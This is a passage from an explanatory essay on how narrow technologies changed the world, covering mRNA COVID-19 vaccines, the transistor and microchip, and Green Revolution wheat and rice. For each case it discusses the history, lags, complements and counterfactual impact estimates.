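| 14 December | First vaccinations outside trials in the United States | 339 |

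Designing the vaccine took a few days. Making the first doses and preparing the trial took another two months, and the trials took about nine months. Even if the designers had finished in an hour, people would have got the vaccine less than a week sooner.

A phase 1 trial checks safety in a small group, usually fewer than 100 people. Phase 2 tests for early signs that the vaccine works and for common side effects, usually in up to a few hundred people. Phase 3 measures how well the vaccine works in a much larger group. Companies often finish one phase before starting the next. They build up large-scale production near the end because they lose most of the money spent on it if the vaccine fails.

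GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the US government's audit office, describes how the American vaccine programme changed this. Companies combined trial phases or ran them at the same time. Some did certain animal studies during the human trials instead of before them, or relied on data from earlier vaccines of the same type. They also began large-scale manufacturing while the trials were still running, and in some cases the government bore the financial risk. By the end of 2020 the programme had committed about $13 billion. In December regulators allowed the vaccines under emergency rules, and planned to keep collecting data before granting a full licence.

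The companies did not skip the small first trials. Every one of them collected early data on safety and antibodies before starting large studies in people. Other parts of the trials were hard to shorten at all. Moderna's volunteers received their second dose 28 days after the first, and the analyses behind the authorizations included about two months of monitoring after that, which already comes to three months. Researchers also had to wait for enough volunteers to catch COVID-19, because they calculate a vaccine's efficacy from the people who fall ill:

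efficacy = 1 − (share of vaccinated people who fall ill ÷ share of unvaccinated people who fall ill)

Both authorized vaccines had an efficacy of about 95%. In two groups of equal size, that means five cases among the vaccinated for every hundred among the unvaccinated. The virus was spreading fast, which helped the trials finish sooner.

Companies began manufacturing during the trials, so production did not delay the first dose, but it limited how many doses followed. By the end of January 2021 companies had released 63.7 million doses in the United States, about a third of what they had contracted to deliver by the end of March. GAO found too few suitable factories and trained staff. One plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week.

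### The decades before 2020

The idea of using mRNA in vaccines was more than 30 years old by 2023, according to the Nobel Prize's *Discoveries concerning nucleoside base modifications that enabled the development of effective mRNA vaccines* (2023). Three problems stood in the way of the vaccine that Moderna designed in January 2020.

Laboratory-made mRNA caused inflammation in the body, and cells made little protein from it. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania reported that chemically modifying some of its building blocks, called nucleosides, prevented the inflammation. Cells also made more protein from the modified mRNA, according to Laboratory Equipment's *2023 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine Goes to mRNA Vaccine Pioneers*.

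The mRNA also had to enter cells before enzymes broke it down. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that researchers in Canada developed a fatty coating for this purpose. The coating consists of lipid nanoparticles, which are tiny particles of several fats, including cholesterol. *The 2020 Pandemic* notes that Moderna had already used them in experimental vaccines against Zika, a form of bird flu and other viruses.

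Finally, the designers needed to know which protein to use and in what shape. Coronaviruses enter cells using a spike protein that changes shape during entry, and the immune system needs to recognize the shape it has beforehand. During earlier vaccine research, NIH researchers had worked out how to hold the spike in that shape. The vaccine's version differs from the natural spike by two amino acids, both replaced with proline, which is stiffer, according to *Recent Update of COVID-19 Vaccines*.

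The design took days because researchers had already solved these problems, one of them specifically for coronaviruses. Designing a vaccine for a virus from an unstudied family might have taken much longer. Dario Amodei, whose forecast of rapid progress appears in the opening section, counts mRNA vaccines among biology's rare major discoveries. This history suggests that the discovery was the method rather than the vaccine designed in January 2020.

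The method also works better against some diseases than others. More than forty years after scientists identified HIV, there is still no effective vaccine against it. HIV mutates quickly and inserts its genes into the DNA of human cells, where the immune system cannot detect them. Almost nobody clears the infection naturally, so researchers lack the example of a successful immune response that they had for smallpox and COVID-19. A company could write mRNA instructions for an HIV protein in a few days, but researchers do not yet know which proteins would produce lasting protection, and a faster way to make vaccines does not solve that problem. The difficulty is milder with influenza, for which vaccines exist, but none yet works against all strains.

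### How many lives vaccines have saved

*Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* (Shattock, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) estimates that vaccines prevented 154 million deaths between 1974 and 2024, 146 million of them among children under five. It also attributes 40% of the fall in infant mortality over those years to vaccination. The measles vaccine made the largest contribution. The period begins with the founding of WHO's Expanded Programme on Immunization, which grew out of the smallpox campaign. The share of the world's children receiving three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough rose from less than 5% in 1974 to 86% by 2019.

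To get this figure, Shattock and colleagues combined 22 models covering 14 diseases in 194 countries. For each disease, they estimated how many people would have died with no vaccination since 1974 and subtracted the number who did die. The total excludes the smallpox and COVID-19 vaccines discussed above. The models also count the protection unvaccinated people get because vaccinated people pass on fewer infections. Where data were missing, Shattock and colleagues used data from other years or similar countries, and they warn that their uncertainty ranges are not real limits on the final result.

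An earlier study, *Lives saved with vaccination for 10 pathogens across 112 countries*, estimates that vaccination prevented 50 million deaths between 2000 and 2019, or 2.5 million a year. The newer study, which covers more diseases and countries, estimates an average of 3.1 million a year. The agreement is reassuring, but the two studies share some models, so they could share errors.

Estimates for COVID-19 vaccines differ far more. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, fitted a model of the epidemic to deaths in 185 countries and territories, then ran it again without vaccines. Because many countries record deaths poorly, they did this separately for officially reported COVID-19 deaths and for excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in a normal year). John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his colleagues published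 a much lower estimate in 2025 (summarized in HealthDay, 2025). A third estimate, reported in CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months*, was also well below Watson's.

| Study | Period | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues, from reported deaths | December 2020 to December 2021 | 14.4 million |
| Watson and colleagues, from excess deaths | December 2020 to December 2021 | 19.8 million |
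| Study reported by CIDRAP, in 141 countries | First eight months | 2.4 million |
| Ioannidis and colleagues, reported by HealthDay | Start of vaccination to October 2024 | 2.5 million (1.4 to 4.0 million) |

Ioannidis's figure is between a sixth and an eighth of Watson's, although it covers almost four years instead of one. *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination*, from the European HIV patients' organization EATG, also notes this.

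Such estimates can differ widely because they multiply several uncertain assumptions together. Watson and colleagues found that their estimate rises if they assume a higher fatality rate, and it also depends on how well the vaccines prevent deaths. Suppose a billion vaccinated people would otherwise have caught the virus. If it would have killed 0.5% of them and the vaccine prevents 90% of those deaths, it saves 4.5 million lives. If the figures are 0.2% and 60%, it saves 1.2 million. Counting protection for unvaccinated people cannot explain the gap, because Watson and colleagues attribute 15.5 million of their 19.8 million lives saved to direct protection.

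Watson's counterfactual probably makes the estimate of lives saved too high. It assumes that the virus would have had the same opportunities to spread without vaccines as it had with them. But many governments lifted restrictions because people were vaccinated. Without vaccines, they would probably have kept more restrictions, and more people would have stayed at home by choice. In that case, some of the vaccines' benefit was months of normal life rather than lives saved. Watson and colleagues say they did not try to predict such responses.

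Correcting for this would bring Watson's figure closer to the lower ones, but nobody can say by how much because the pandemic's true death toll is uncertain. Every estimate in the table is in the millions, which is enough to support the argument that a specific technology can do enormous good.

### Answers to the five questions

1. *What was narrow?* Each vaccine was, since it prevents one disease. The mRNA method is broader than any single vaccine but still limited to medicine, and it resembles the breeding of hybrid corn, Griliches's example of a method that yields one invention after another. The people who developed it had to combine immunology, the chemistry of fats and the study of protein shapes. Eradicating smallpox called for another set of skills, including getting reluctant officials to report cases.

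2. *Who chose the problem and judged the results?* People did in both cases. Jenner chose the test and judged it himself, and the Royal Society was not convinced. In 2020 governments chose which vaccines to pay for, and regulators decided what evidence was good enough. The smallpox programme also had to revise its methods as it went along. *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs* concludes that eradication would have failed without research in the field and the laboratory throughout.

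3. *How long were the lags?* For smallpox, the invention lag was at least 28 years, counting from Fewster's patient, and effective vaccination took more than 170 years to reach every country. For mRNA vaccines the invention lag was at least 27 years, or eleven months if one counts only from the arrival of the new virus. Diffusion was very fast but uneven. Within a year 56% of the world's people had received at least one dose of some COVID-19 vaccine, but fewer than 4% of people in low-income countries were fully vaccinated, compared with 69% in high-income ones.

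4. *Which complements did it need?* Both needed many, but at different times. Most of the smallpox vaccine's complements, such as freeze-drying and the needle, came more than 150 years after Jenner's test, which is why the benefits took so long to spread. The mRNA vaccines' scientific complements were ready before the virus appeared. Factories and supplies were not, and governments paid heavily to expand them in a hurry.

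5. *What would have happened without it?* Without Jenner, somebody else would probably have established cowpox vaccination within a few decades, since others had already tried it. Variolation was a poor substitute because people who underwent it could pass smallpox on, so it could hardly have eradicated the disease. Without mRNA, countries would have relied on other COVID-19 vaccines, several of which were already in late trials by January 2021. Watson's and Ioannidis's figures cover all COVID-19 vaccines together, so the mRNA method deserves credit for only part of them, just as Haber and Bosch do for the people fed by synthetic nitrogen.

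## The transistor and the microchip

A transistor is an electronic component that uses a small signal to control a larger current. It can amplify a weak signal or switch a current on and off. Physicists at Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, invented it in 1947. Manufacturers now put billions of transistors on one microchip. The transistor's capability is as narrow as that of ammonia or a vaccine, but it became a general-purpose technology, used in most sectors of the economy.

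### From a switch to a computer

Two switches placed one after the other pass current only if both are on, while two placed side by side pass current if either is on. A third arrangement reverses a signal, so that the output is off when the input is on. Engineers can build any rule of logic from these three arrangements. Adding two binary digits, for example, takes two rules: write 1 if exactly one of the digits is 1, and carry 1 if both are. Circuits that feed their output back into their input can hold a value, which provides memory.

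A computer keeps its instructions in memory as numbers, and each number determines which circuits act next and on what data. To give the machine a new job, people change the numbers and leave the wiring alone. The switches' capabilities are as narrow as before, and the variety comes from the programs. Somebody has to write those programs, so a machine that can run any program is not yet a general problem-solver.

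Transistors combine well because each one outputs the same kind of signal it takes as input, and amplification keeps that signal strong enough to operate several more transistors. Narrow AI systems do not fit together so easily. For example, a speech recognizer cannot use a predicted protein structure as input, so the success of the transistor is poor evidence that many narrow AI systems would combine into a general one.

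The switches also have to be very reliable. Suppose a computer has 10,000 of them and stops when any one fails. If each switch lasts 10,000 hours on average, the computer will run for about an hour at a time. Manufacturers eventually made germanium transistors that failed less than once per hundred million hours of use, as Ian Ross reports in *The Foundation of the Silicon Age*. At that rate, the same computer would run for more than a year on average.

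### An idea that waited for better crystals

Before the transistor, engineers amplified and switched signals with vacuum tubes, which control a stream of electrons inside an evacuated glass bulb, and with relays, switches moved by electromagnets. Both worked well enough in the 1940s to run an automatic telephone network. But Mervin Kelly, the director of research at Bell Labs, expected them to limit telephony eventually, because relays were slow and tubes wore out quickly and used a lot of power. In 1945 he set up a group to study semiconductors, hoping it would find a replacement.

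Semiconductors, such as germanium and silicon, conduct electricity, but less well than metals. Small amounts of impurities change how they conduct. In n-type material, electrons, which are negatively charged, carry most of the current. In p-type material, holes carry most of it. A hole is a place where an electron is missing, and it behaves like a positive charge. Every semiconductor contains both electrons and holes, and physicists call the scarcer kind minority carriers.

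The idea of a semiconductor amplifier was already twenty years old. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for one in 1926, and Oskar Heil filed another in 1934, according to the Computer History Museum's *1926*. Lilienfeld's design used what physicists now call the field effect, in which an external electric field changes the number of free charges in a material, and so the current through it. But according to Invention & Technology, a magazine of engineering history, there is no sign that he ever built a working model, and the crystals of his time would have made it work badly.

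Those crystals improved during the Second World War, when researchers at Bell Labs, Purdue University and elsewhere purified germanium and silicon for radar detectors. Purity mattered because a single antimony atom among ten million germanium atoms makes a big difference to how well the crystal conducts, according to *Semiconductor research leading to the point contact transistor* (Bardeen, 1956).

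### The discovery at Bell Labs

William Shockley, who led the semiconductor group, had designed a field-effect amplifier that his calculations showed should work, but it did not. Nelson (1962), in *The Link Between Science and Invention*, reports that the measured effect was about a thousandth of the predicted size and sometimes went in the wrong direction.

In March 1946 the theorist John Bardeen proposed as an explanation that electrons were getting trapped at the surface of the semiconductor, in what he called surface states, and shielding the interior from the field. Bardeen calculated that fewer than one trap per hundred surface atoms would be enough. He and Walter Brattain, a skilled experimenter, spent the next year and a half studying the surface.

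*The Surface State Job* (Laws, 2022) describes the last month of this work. On 17 November 1947 the chemist Robert Gibney suggested applying a voltage through a liquid electrolyte, which neutralized the surface states. Four days later Brattain had an amplifier, though it worked only at very low frequencies. He and Bardeen then found they didn't need the liquid. Brattain glued gold foil to a plastic wedge, slit the foil at the tip with a razor blade to make two contacts a paper's thickness apart, and pressed them onto germanium with a spring. On 16 December this device, the point-contact transistor, amplified a signal about a hundredfold.

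In the point-contact transistor, one contact fed holes into n-type germanium, where they were the minority carriers, and these holes increased the current through the other contact. This was not the field effect. Nelson stresses that Bardeen and Brattain had not run the experiment hoping to see this. Someone who judged experiments only by the strength of the field effect might have discarded the result. Judging them by amplification would have preserved the result but left it unexplained, and the explanation led to a better device.

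Shockley was pleased for the group but frustrated that he was not one of the inventors, and he worked on the theory alone. On 23 January 1948 he conceived the junction transistor, a thin layer of p-type material between two layers of n-type, or the reverse. A small voltage on the middle layer lets electrons in from one side. If the layer is thin and pure enough, most of them cross it and come out at the other side before they can fall into a hole. The few that do not cross determine how much current the middle layer needs, so

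amplification of current = share of electrons that cross ÷ share that do not

If 99% of the charge carriers cross the transistor's middle layer, a current into that layer controls a current 99 times as large, compared with only nine times as large if 90% cross.

Shockley could have worked this out earlier. Nelson points out that a well-known 1931 article by the physicist A. H. Wilson contained most of the necessary theory, but that almost everyone ignored minority carriers until the 1947 experiment drew attention to them. A faster or more careful thinker might have developed the theory more than a decade sooner, but would still have needed suitable single crystals of germanium. Gordon Teal and John Little grew the first of these at Bell Labs late in 1948, and the team did not make one with a thin enough middle layer until April 1950.

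Nelson counted about thirteen people who played a major part in the discovery, including theorists, experimenters, a physical chemist, a circuit expert and metallurgists. Bell Labs had put several of these specialists in one group so that they could help each other, but nobody could have planned who would need whose help. The group did not choose the best design from a list of possible amplifiers, and could not have, because nobody had thought of the most successful one when the work began. Mittasch, by contrast, knew roughly what kind of mixture he was looking for when he began his search for an ammonia catalyst.

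### From one transistor to the microchip

Workers built early transistors by hand, and slamming a door could change how they performed. By mid-1952, Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing company, was making more than 6,000 transistors a month, mostly for telephone switching and hearing aids. According to Nelson, Bell Labs spent more on making transistors reliable and economical than on the research that produced them.

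Much of the later progress came from learning to make many transistors at once. In 1955 Carl Frosch and Link Derick at Bell Labs discovered that a thin layer of silicon dioxide, grown on silicon, blocked certain impurities. If they etched windows in this layer, the impurities entered the silicon only through the windows. Two colleagues found they could mark out the windows with light, using a coating that protects the oxide from etching. Manufacturers could then form transistors all over a wafer, or slice, of silicon in the same few steps. Nobody found a similar protective layer for germanium, which soon lost its place as the main transistor material.

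Manufacturers usually removed the oxide afterwards because they thought it was contaminated. Jean Hoerni, a physicist at the California company Fairchild Semiconductor, proposed leaving it on to protect the sensitive parts underneath. He wrote the idea down in December 1957, but Fairchild was busy getting its first products into production and did not pursue it until 1959, according to the Computer History Museum's *1959*. His planar process made transistors more reliable and left a flat, insulated surface for wiring.

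An integrated circuit, or microchip, puts several transistors and their connections on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments invented one in July 1958, but he joined its parts with thin wires. In January 1959, Robert Noyce of Fairchild proposed printing the connections as a layer of metal over Hoerni's oxide, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Invention of the planar IC*. Attaching wires by hand was expensive and would probably have kept transistors from getting much smaller, as The Chip Letter's *The Invention of the Integrated Circuit* explains.

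An example with invented prices shows why printing the wiring mattered so much for cost. Suppose processing a wafer with 10,000 transistors costs $1,000, or ten cents per transistor. Halving the transistors' length and width fits 40,000 on the same wafer and cuts the cost to 2.5 cents each. But if someone also has to attach wires at ten cents per transistor, the total falls only from 20 cents to 12.5. If the wiring is printed too, smaller transistors make the whole circuit cheaper, as long as processing a wafer does not become much more expensive.

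Manufacturers now mostly use the metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS) transistor, which works by the field effect. A voltage on a metal plate, separated from the silicon by a thin layer of oxide, draws charges to the silicon's surface and opens a path for current. Ross and a colleague had built a different kind of field-effect transistor in 1952, but the MOS version needed an oxide that left very few surface states. EEJournal dates the first working MOS device to the very end of the 1950s and commercial products to the 1960s, so it took more than thirty years to develop Lilienfeld's basic idea into the kind of switch used in today's chips.

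### How much research Moore's law takes

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It is named after Gordon Moore, who directed research at Fairchild and later co-founded Intel. Chip companies had to do more and more research to keep up this pace. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

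In a 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues explain how they measure this:

research productivity = yearly growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

They use a steady growth rate of 35% a year, which doubles the number of transistors every two years if it compounds continuously. To estimate the number of researchers, they add up research spending by 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip equipment, using patents to estimate how much of the conglomerates' spending went on semiconductors. They then divide the total by the average income of men with a college degree, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. As the OECD points out, this is not a headcount, because companies also spend the money on equipment and materials.

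By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity fell 18-fold. If companies had kept only as many researchers as in 1971, working at 2014 productivity, a doubling would have taken about 36 years.

Estimates of the fall for the whole industry range from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on what counts as relevant research. The headline figure is also based on the assumption that twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. Some researchers duplicate each other's work, so Bloom and colleagues also test a version in which output rises with the number of researchers to the power of three-quarters. Since 18 to that power is about 9, productivity would still have fallen about ninefold.

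The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* raises a more basic objection, that it is odd to treat constant exponential growth as the normal case. At one doubling every two years, a chip in 2014 had about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971, so the next doubling added far more transistors. Measured by transistors added per researcher, productivity rose more than 150,000-fold. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That is the right question for judging whether progress can continue at the same percentage rate, but greater difficulty in sustaining exponential growth does not show that researchers have become worse at improving chips.

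The finding makes the transistor look less like an invention that people could build once and then use. Its benefits kept growing for more than forty years because companies hired more people to improve it, and those people were general problem-solvers. A measure based on spending cannot show how much of their work required general ability. Some of it probably resembled Mittasch's testing of catalysts, and a narrow program might have done that part.

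### Why productivity rose so late

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour grew by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973, but by only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*. Output per hour doubles in about 21 years at the earlier rate and about 58 years at the later one.

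*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviews the usual explanations. One is that computers made up only a small share of the economy and of its capital. If computers generate 1% of national income and the amount of computing grows by 20% a year, they add only about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. Another is that economists measure output badly in services, where companies use many computers. Businesses also needed software and new procedures, as the banks with their mainframes did, and factories had been slow to benefit from electric motors for similar reasons.

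Productivity grew faster after 1995, and the National Academies' *Enhancing Productivity Growth in the Information Age* (2007) traces part of this to chips. Stronger competition shortened the semiconductor product cycle from three years to two, so chip prices fell faster and computer prices followed. *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*, in Issues in Science and Technology, finds that computer prices fell much more slowly than chip prices because chips account for less than half the cost of a computer.

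Economists disagreed about how long the faster growth would last. *Information Technology and the U.S. Economy* treats semiconductors as the foundation of the recovery and also describes a revival of productivity outside the computer industry. Robert Gordon, whom Bloom and colleagues cite, argues that the strong growth between 1996 and 2004 was temporary. On either view, almost half a century passed between Brattain's experiment with gold foil and a clear effect on national productivity.

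### The decree that opened Bell's patents

AT&T dominated the American telephone business, and the US government sued it for shutting competitors out of the telephone equipment market. A 1956 consent decree settled the case and required AT&T to license all its existing patents without charge, including those unrelated to telephones.

To measure the effect of this, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on closely matched patents from other companies. They found a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. In a 2017 version of the study, Watzinger and colleagues estimated that inventions building on Bell's patents increased by 17%, and attributed the increase mainly to young and small companies.

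These results cover all of Bell's patents, so they do not measure the effect on transistors alone. Other companies were working on transistors before the decree. General Electric announced an easily manufactured type in 1952, and Texas Instruments made the first silicon transistor in 1954. The decree therefore probably sped up the spread of the technology rather than starting it. It is still a good example of a legal change that increased the use of existing inventions.

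### What would have happened without it

If Bell Labs had failed, somebody else would probably have invented the transistor within a few years. Two German physicists, Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, built one independently near Paris, according to an article on the history website Bunk. Mataré had noticed something promising in 1944, when he was working on germanium and silicon devices for Germany's armed forces, and the two men followed it up after the war. The Purdue group had good germanium too. Several laboratories had got much of what they needed from wartime radar at about the same time.

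Without the transistor, large organizations would probably still have had computers, but they would have been bigger and more expensive, with fewer uses. Computers ran on vacuum tubes before the transistor, and manufacturers kept improving the tubes. In 1962 Nelson reported that tubes still earned about twice as much revenue as transistors and were cheaper for most jobs where size and efficiency mattered little. He thought the transistor's main effect was to make new products worthwhile, such as compact computers and electronics for aircraft and satellites.

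The transistor's advantage over the vacuum tube grew much larger once manufacturers could print whole circuits. Even at one watt each, a billion vacuum tubes would need a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, to do the work of a chip that fits in a phone. Better tubes could compete with the transistors of 1950 but not with the chips of later decades. Anyone estimating the transistor's value soon after its invention would therefore have missed most of it.

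### Answers to the five questions

1. *What was narrow?* The component was, and it stayed narrow while its uses multiplied. The search was broader than the catalyst search at BASF, because the Bell group changed its theory and its design as results came in. Later work on manufacturing contained narrower problems, such as finding a material that would mask germanium.

2. *Who chose the problem and judged the results?* Kelly chose the general aim, and Shockley and his colleagues chose the experiments. Customers with unusual needs later helped to decide what counted as good enough. The Computer History Museum (2017) credits worries about the reliability of the Minuteman missile's guidance computer with prompting Hoerni's planar process, and names the Apollo spacecraft's computer as the first production computer to commit to integrated circuits of the modern, single-piece kind.

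3. *How long were the lags?* The invention lag was about 21 years from Lilienfeld's patent filing, though only two and a half from the founding of Kelly's group. Hearing aids used transistors within five years. Diffusion through the economy took decades, and a chip of the 1990s was a very different product from the transistor of 1947.

4. *Which complements did it need?* The inventors needed pure crystals and the quantum theory of solids. Manufacturers needed ways to print fine patterns on silicon. Users needed programs, and people to write them, which is probably the largest complement of all, because every new use of a computer calls for more.

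5. *What would have happened without it?* Without Bell Labs, there would probably have been a short delay. Without any transistor, computing would have remained expensive and fairly rare. This makes the transistor the strongest support so far for the claim that a narrow technology can change the world, although people had to find nearly all of its uses after they had invented it.

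## The Green Revolution in wheat and rice

In the second half of the 1960s, farmers in India, Pakistan and several other countries began to sow new short-stemmed varieties of wheat and rice. With enough water and fertilizer, the new wheats could yield two or three times as much grain as the best older ones. Journalists called the change the Green Revolution. By then, factories could supply large amounts of nitrogen fertilizer, but traditional wheat and rice could not make full use of it.

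### Why tall cereals fall over

Nitrogen fertilizer makes cereal plants grow taller and carry heavier ears. Traditional wheat and rice varieties already had long, thin stems, so heavily fertilized crops tended to topple in wind or rain before harvest, a problem farmers call lodging. Fallen grain rots and is hard to gather, so fertilizer beyond a modest dose did little good and could reduce the harvest.

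A shorter, stiffer stem can hold up a heavier ear. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) adds that short plants turn more of their energy into grain because they use less of it for stalks and leaves. Norman Borlaug, the American plant breeder who led the wheat programme in Mexico, said in his Nobel lecture, *The Green Revolution, Peace, and Humanity* (1970), that a kilogram of nitrogen gave ten extra kilograms of grain with the old wheats and 20 to 25 or more with the new ones.

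The short stem came from Norin 10, a Japanese wheat. American breeders received it in 1946, according to the reference publisher Salem Press. Evenson and Gollin (2001) recount in *The Green Revolution at the End of the Twentieth Century* that Orville Vogel, a breeder in Washington State, had introduced the trait into his own wheats by 1949, and that Borlaug's programme in Mexico got it in 1953. Borlaug still had to combine the short stem with other traits. Shaikh-Lesko, in *Wheat Whisperer, circa 1953*, describes a cross between a descendant of Norin 10 and Chapingo 53, a tall wheat that resisted stem rust, a fungal disease. The offspring varied widely, and Borlaug kept those with strong, short stems and good farming qualities.

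Biologists found out only decades later that the dwarfing genes from Norin 10 make a plant respond less to gibberellin, a hormone that lengthens stems.

For rice, the Ford and Rockefeller Foundations helped set up the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines in 1960. In 1962 its breeders crossed a tall Indonesian rice with a short one from Taiwan, and in 1966 they released the result as IR8. Gollin and colleagues report that the institute averaged more than 2,500 crosses a year in its early years, while India's whole national rice programme made a few dozen a year around 1960.

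### Two harvests a year

A cross is only the start of a breeder's work, because the offspring differ from one another and do not breed true. Wheat mostly fertilizes itself, and each generation of self-fertilization halves the share of gene pairs that still contain two different versions of a gene:

share still mixed after n generations = (1/2)ⁿ

After seven generations, less than 1% of the pairs are still mixed, and a farmer who sows the seed gets much the same crop each time. Seven generations take seven years with one harvest a year, or three and a half with two.

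Borlaug got two harvests a year by carrying seed back and forth between two places in Mexico. His team grew a winter crop at Ciudad Obregón in the north-west, 38 metres above sea level, and a summer crop near Toluca in the central highlands, at 2,090 metres. The National Academy of Sciences' *Norman Borlaug* (2024) calls this shuttle breeding and credits it with at least doubling the rate of progress. Many people opposed the idea at the time because they thought breeders could find high-yielding varieties only in high-yielding places such as Ciudad Obregón, and that the seasons at Toluca would be wasted.

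Shuttle breeding also selected for wheat that was insensitive to day length, a benefit Borlaug had not planned. Many wheats flower only when the days reach a certain length, which ties them to one season and a narrow band of latitudes. The two stations lie about eight degrees of latitude apart, and their crops grew at opposite times of the year. Plants that depended on a particular day length did badly at one of the stations, and the breeders discarded them. After several rounds, most of the surviving plants were insensitive to day length. According to *Norman Borlaug* (Nobel Prize), the dwarf wheats could grow anywhere between the equator and the 40th parallel, a range that includes India and Pakistan.

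Mexico became self-sufficient in wheat in 1956, when work on the short wheats had only just begun, so they were not the cause. Rust-resistant wheats, the first of which Borlaug's programme released in 1948, probably contributed more.

### How India and Pakistan adopted the seeds

Scientists in India and Pakistan began testing the Mexican wheats in 1963. After two years of promising results, Pakistan imported 350 tons of seed and India 250 tons for trials on farms. India bought 18,000 tons in 1966, and Pakistan bought 42,000 tons in 1967. Borlaug estimated that these purchases saved three to five years compared with multiplying a small stock at home.

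By the 1969–70 season, Mexican wheats and their descendants covered 55% of Pakistan's wheat land and 35% of India's. Between 1965 and 1970 the wheat harvest rose from 4.6 to 8.4 million tons in Pakistan and from 12.3 to 20 million tons in India.

Seed can spread this fast because it reproduces. If a hectare takes 100 kilograms of seed and yields three tons, one harvest provides enough seed for thirty hectares, and a farmer can sell or give some of it to neighbours. The breeders worked for public institutions, which gave their varieties away, so no patent holder restricted the seed's spread either.

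But the seeds depended on other inputs, most importantly fertilizer. India's use of nitrogen more than doubled, from 538,000 tons in 1964–65 to 1.2 million tons in 1969–70. The crops also needed a reliable water supply, and Indian farmers sank about 70,000 private tube-wells, which pump up groundwater, in the 1969–70 season alone. Farmers needed credit to pay for all this, and a guaranteed price so that a large harvest would not ruin them. Borlaug considered government policy on credit and prices as important as the seed.

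Some of the groundwork was much older. The Wire's *How India's Green Revolution Really Happened*, a book review, notes that Punjab and western Uttar Pradesh already had canals, improved seeds and many farmers who owned their land. Farming methods also had to change. Borlaug estimated that about three-quarters of the Mexican research on how to grow the new wheats applied directly in India and Pakistan, and local scientists worked out the rest while the imported seed was multiplying.

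### Why Africa gained later and less

Farmers in sub-Saharan Africa relied more on cassava, sorghum and millet. Breeders had done far less work on these crops than on wheat and rice, which rich countries also grew. The international research centres released their first high-yielding wheat in 1965 and their first high-yielding rice and maize in 1966, but they released nothing comparable for millet until 1982, sorghum until 1983 or cassava until 1984. The improved sorghum and millet raised yields only modestly.

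At first, breeders tried to save time by bringing varieties from Asia and Latin America to Africa. Evenson and Gollin report that African farmers adopted few of these varieties other than wheat in the 1960s and 1970s. According to IAASTD, an international assessment of agricultural science, some suited local conditions less well than traditional varieties, and others lacked the taste or texture people wanted. Africa's growing conditions also vary far more from place to place than South Asia's, as Walker and Alwang point out, so a variety that succeeds in one district may fail in the next. Adoption picked up only after breeders began working with locally adapted plants and produced suitable varieties in the 1980s.

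Zvi Griliches had seen the same thing with hybrid corn in the United States. Farmers in Alabama started growing it about twenty years after farmers in Iowa because Iowa's hybrids were useless in Alabama and breeders had to develop new ones. Even in Asia, IR8 did poorly in the monsoon areas of India and in what is now Bangladesh. Evenson and Gollin estimate that the first short rice varieties would have suited only about 35% of India's irrigated and rain-fed rice land. Later varieties, bred to resist local pests and diseases, raised the share to more than 80%.

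Plant breeding added roughly 1% a year to Asian farm output in the 1970s and 1980s, but only a quarter as much in sub-Saharan Africa. Evenson and Gollin accept that bad government and weak institutions also held Africa back, but consider the lack of earlier research on its crops more important. Adoption rose once suitable varieties existed, which supports their view. But African farmers also had less irrigation and poorer roads, so better seed alone would probably not have given them Asia's results.

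### How large the effect was

*Assessing the Impact of the Green Revolution, 1960 to 2000* (Evenson and Gollin, 2003) summarizes a study of eleven crops, for which more than 400 breeding programmes had produced over 8,000 modern varieties. It concludes that consumers generally gained because food became cheaper, while farmers gained only where their costs fell by more than their prices.

By lowering the price of grain, new seed could hurt farmers who had no suitable variety. Suppose grain costs $100 a ton to grow and sells for $120. New seed cuts the cost to $70, and the larger supply lowers the price to $90. A farmer with the new seed still makes $20 a ton, while one without it now loses $10.

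In their 2001 paper, Evenson and Gollin used a model of world food markets to estimate what would have happened if breeding had brought developing countries no gains after 1965. Food crops would have cost 35% to 66% more in 1999, and 32 to 42 million more young children would have been malnourished. Farmers in rich countries would have grown and exported more, which would have limited the rise in prices.

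The accuracy of such a model depends on its assumptions about how farmers and buyers respond to prices. Gollin and colleagues tried to measure the effect more directly. Much else changed in poor countries after 1965, so they used differences in when breeders released new varieties of each crop. Good weather and new tractors help cassava as well as wheat, so if a country's wheat yields start rising faster than its cassava yields soon after new wheats become available, the new wheats are the likely cause.

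They compared sixteen improved crops in 90 developing countries with each other and with nine minor crops, such as quinoa and taro, that breeders had largely neglected. Before the new varieties came out, yields of the improved crops had followed the same trend as the others. Ten years afterwards they were 9% higher relative to the other crops, and after forty years 75% higher. The gain grew slowly because farmers took time to switch and because breeders kept producing better varieties.

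Next, they worked out how much each country stood to gain, given what it had been growing in the early 1960s:

predicted yield ratio = sum over all crops of (crop's share of production × ratio by which new varieties raised its yield)

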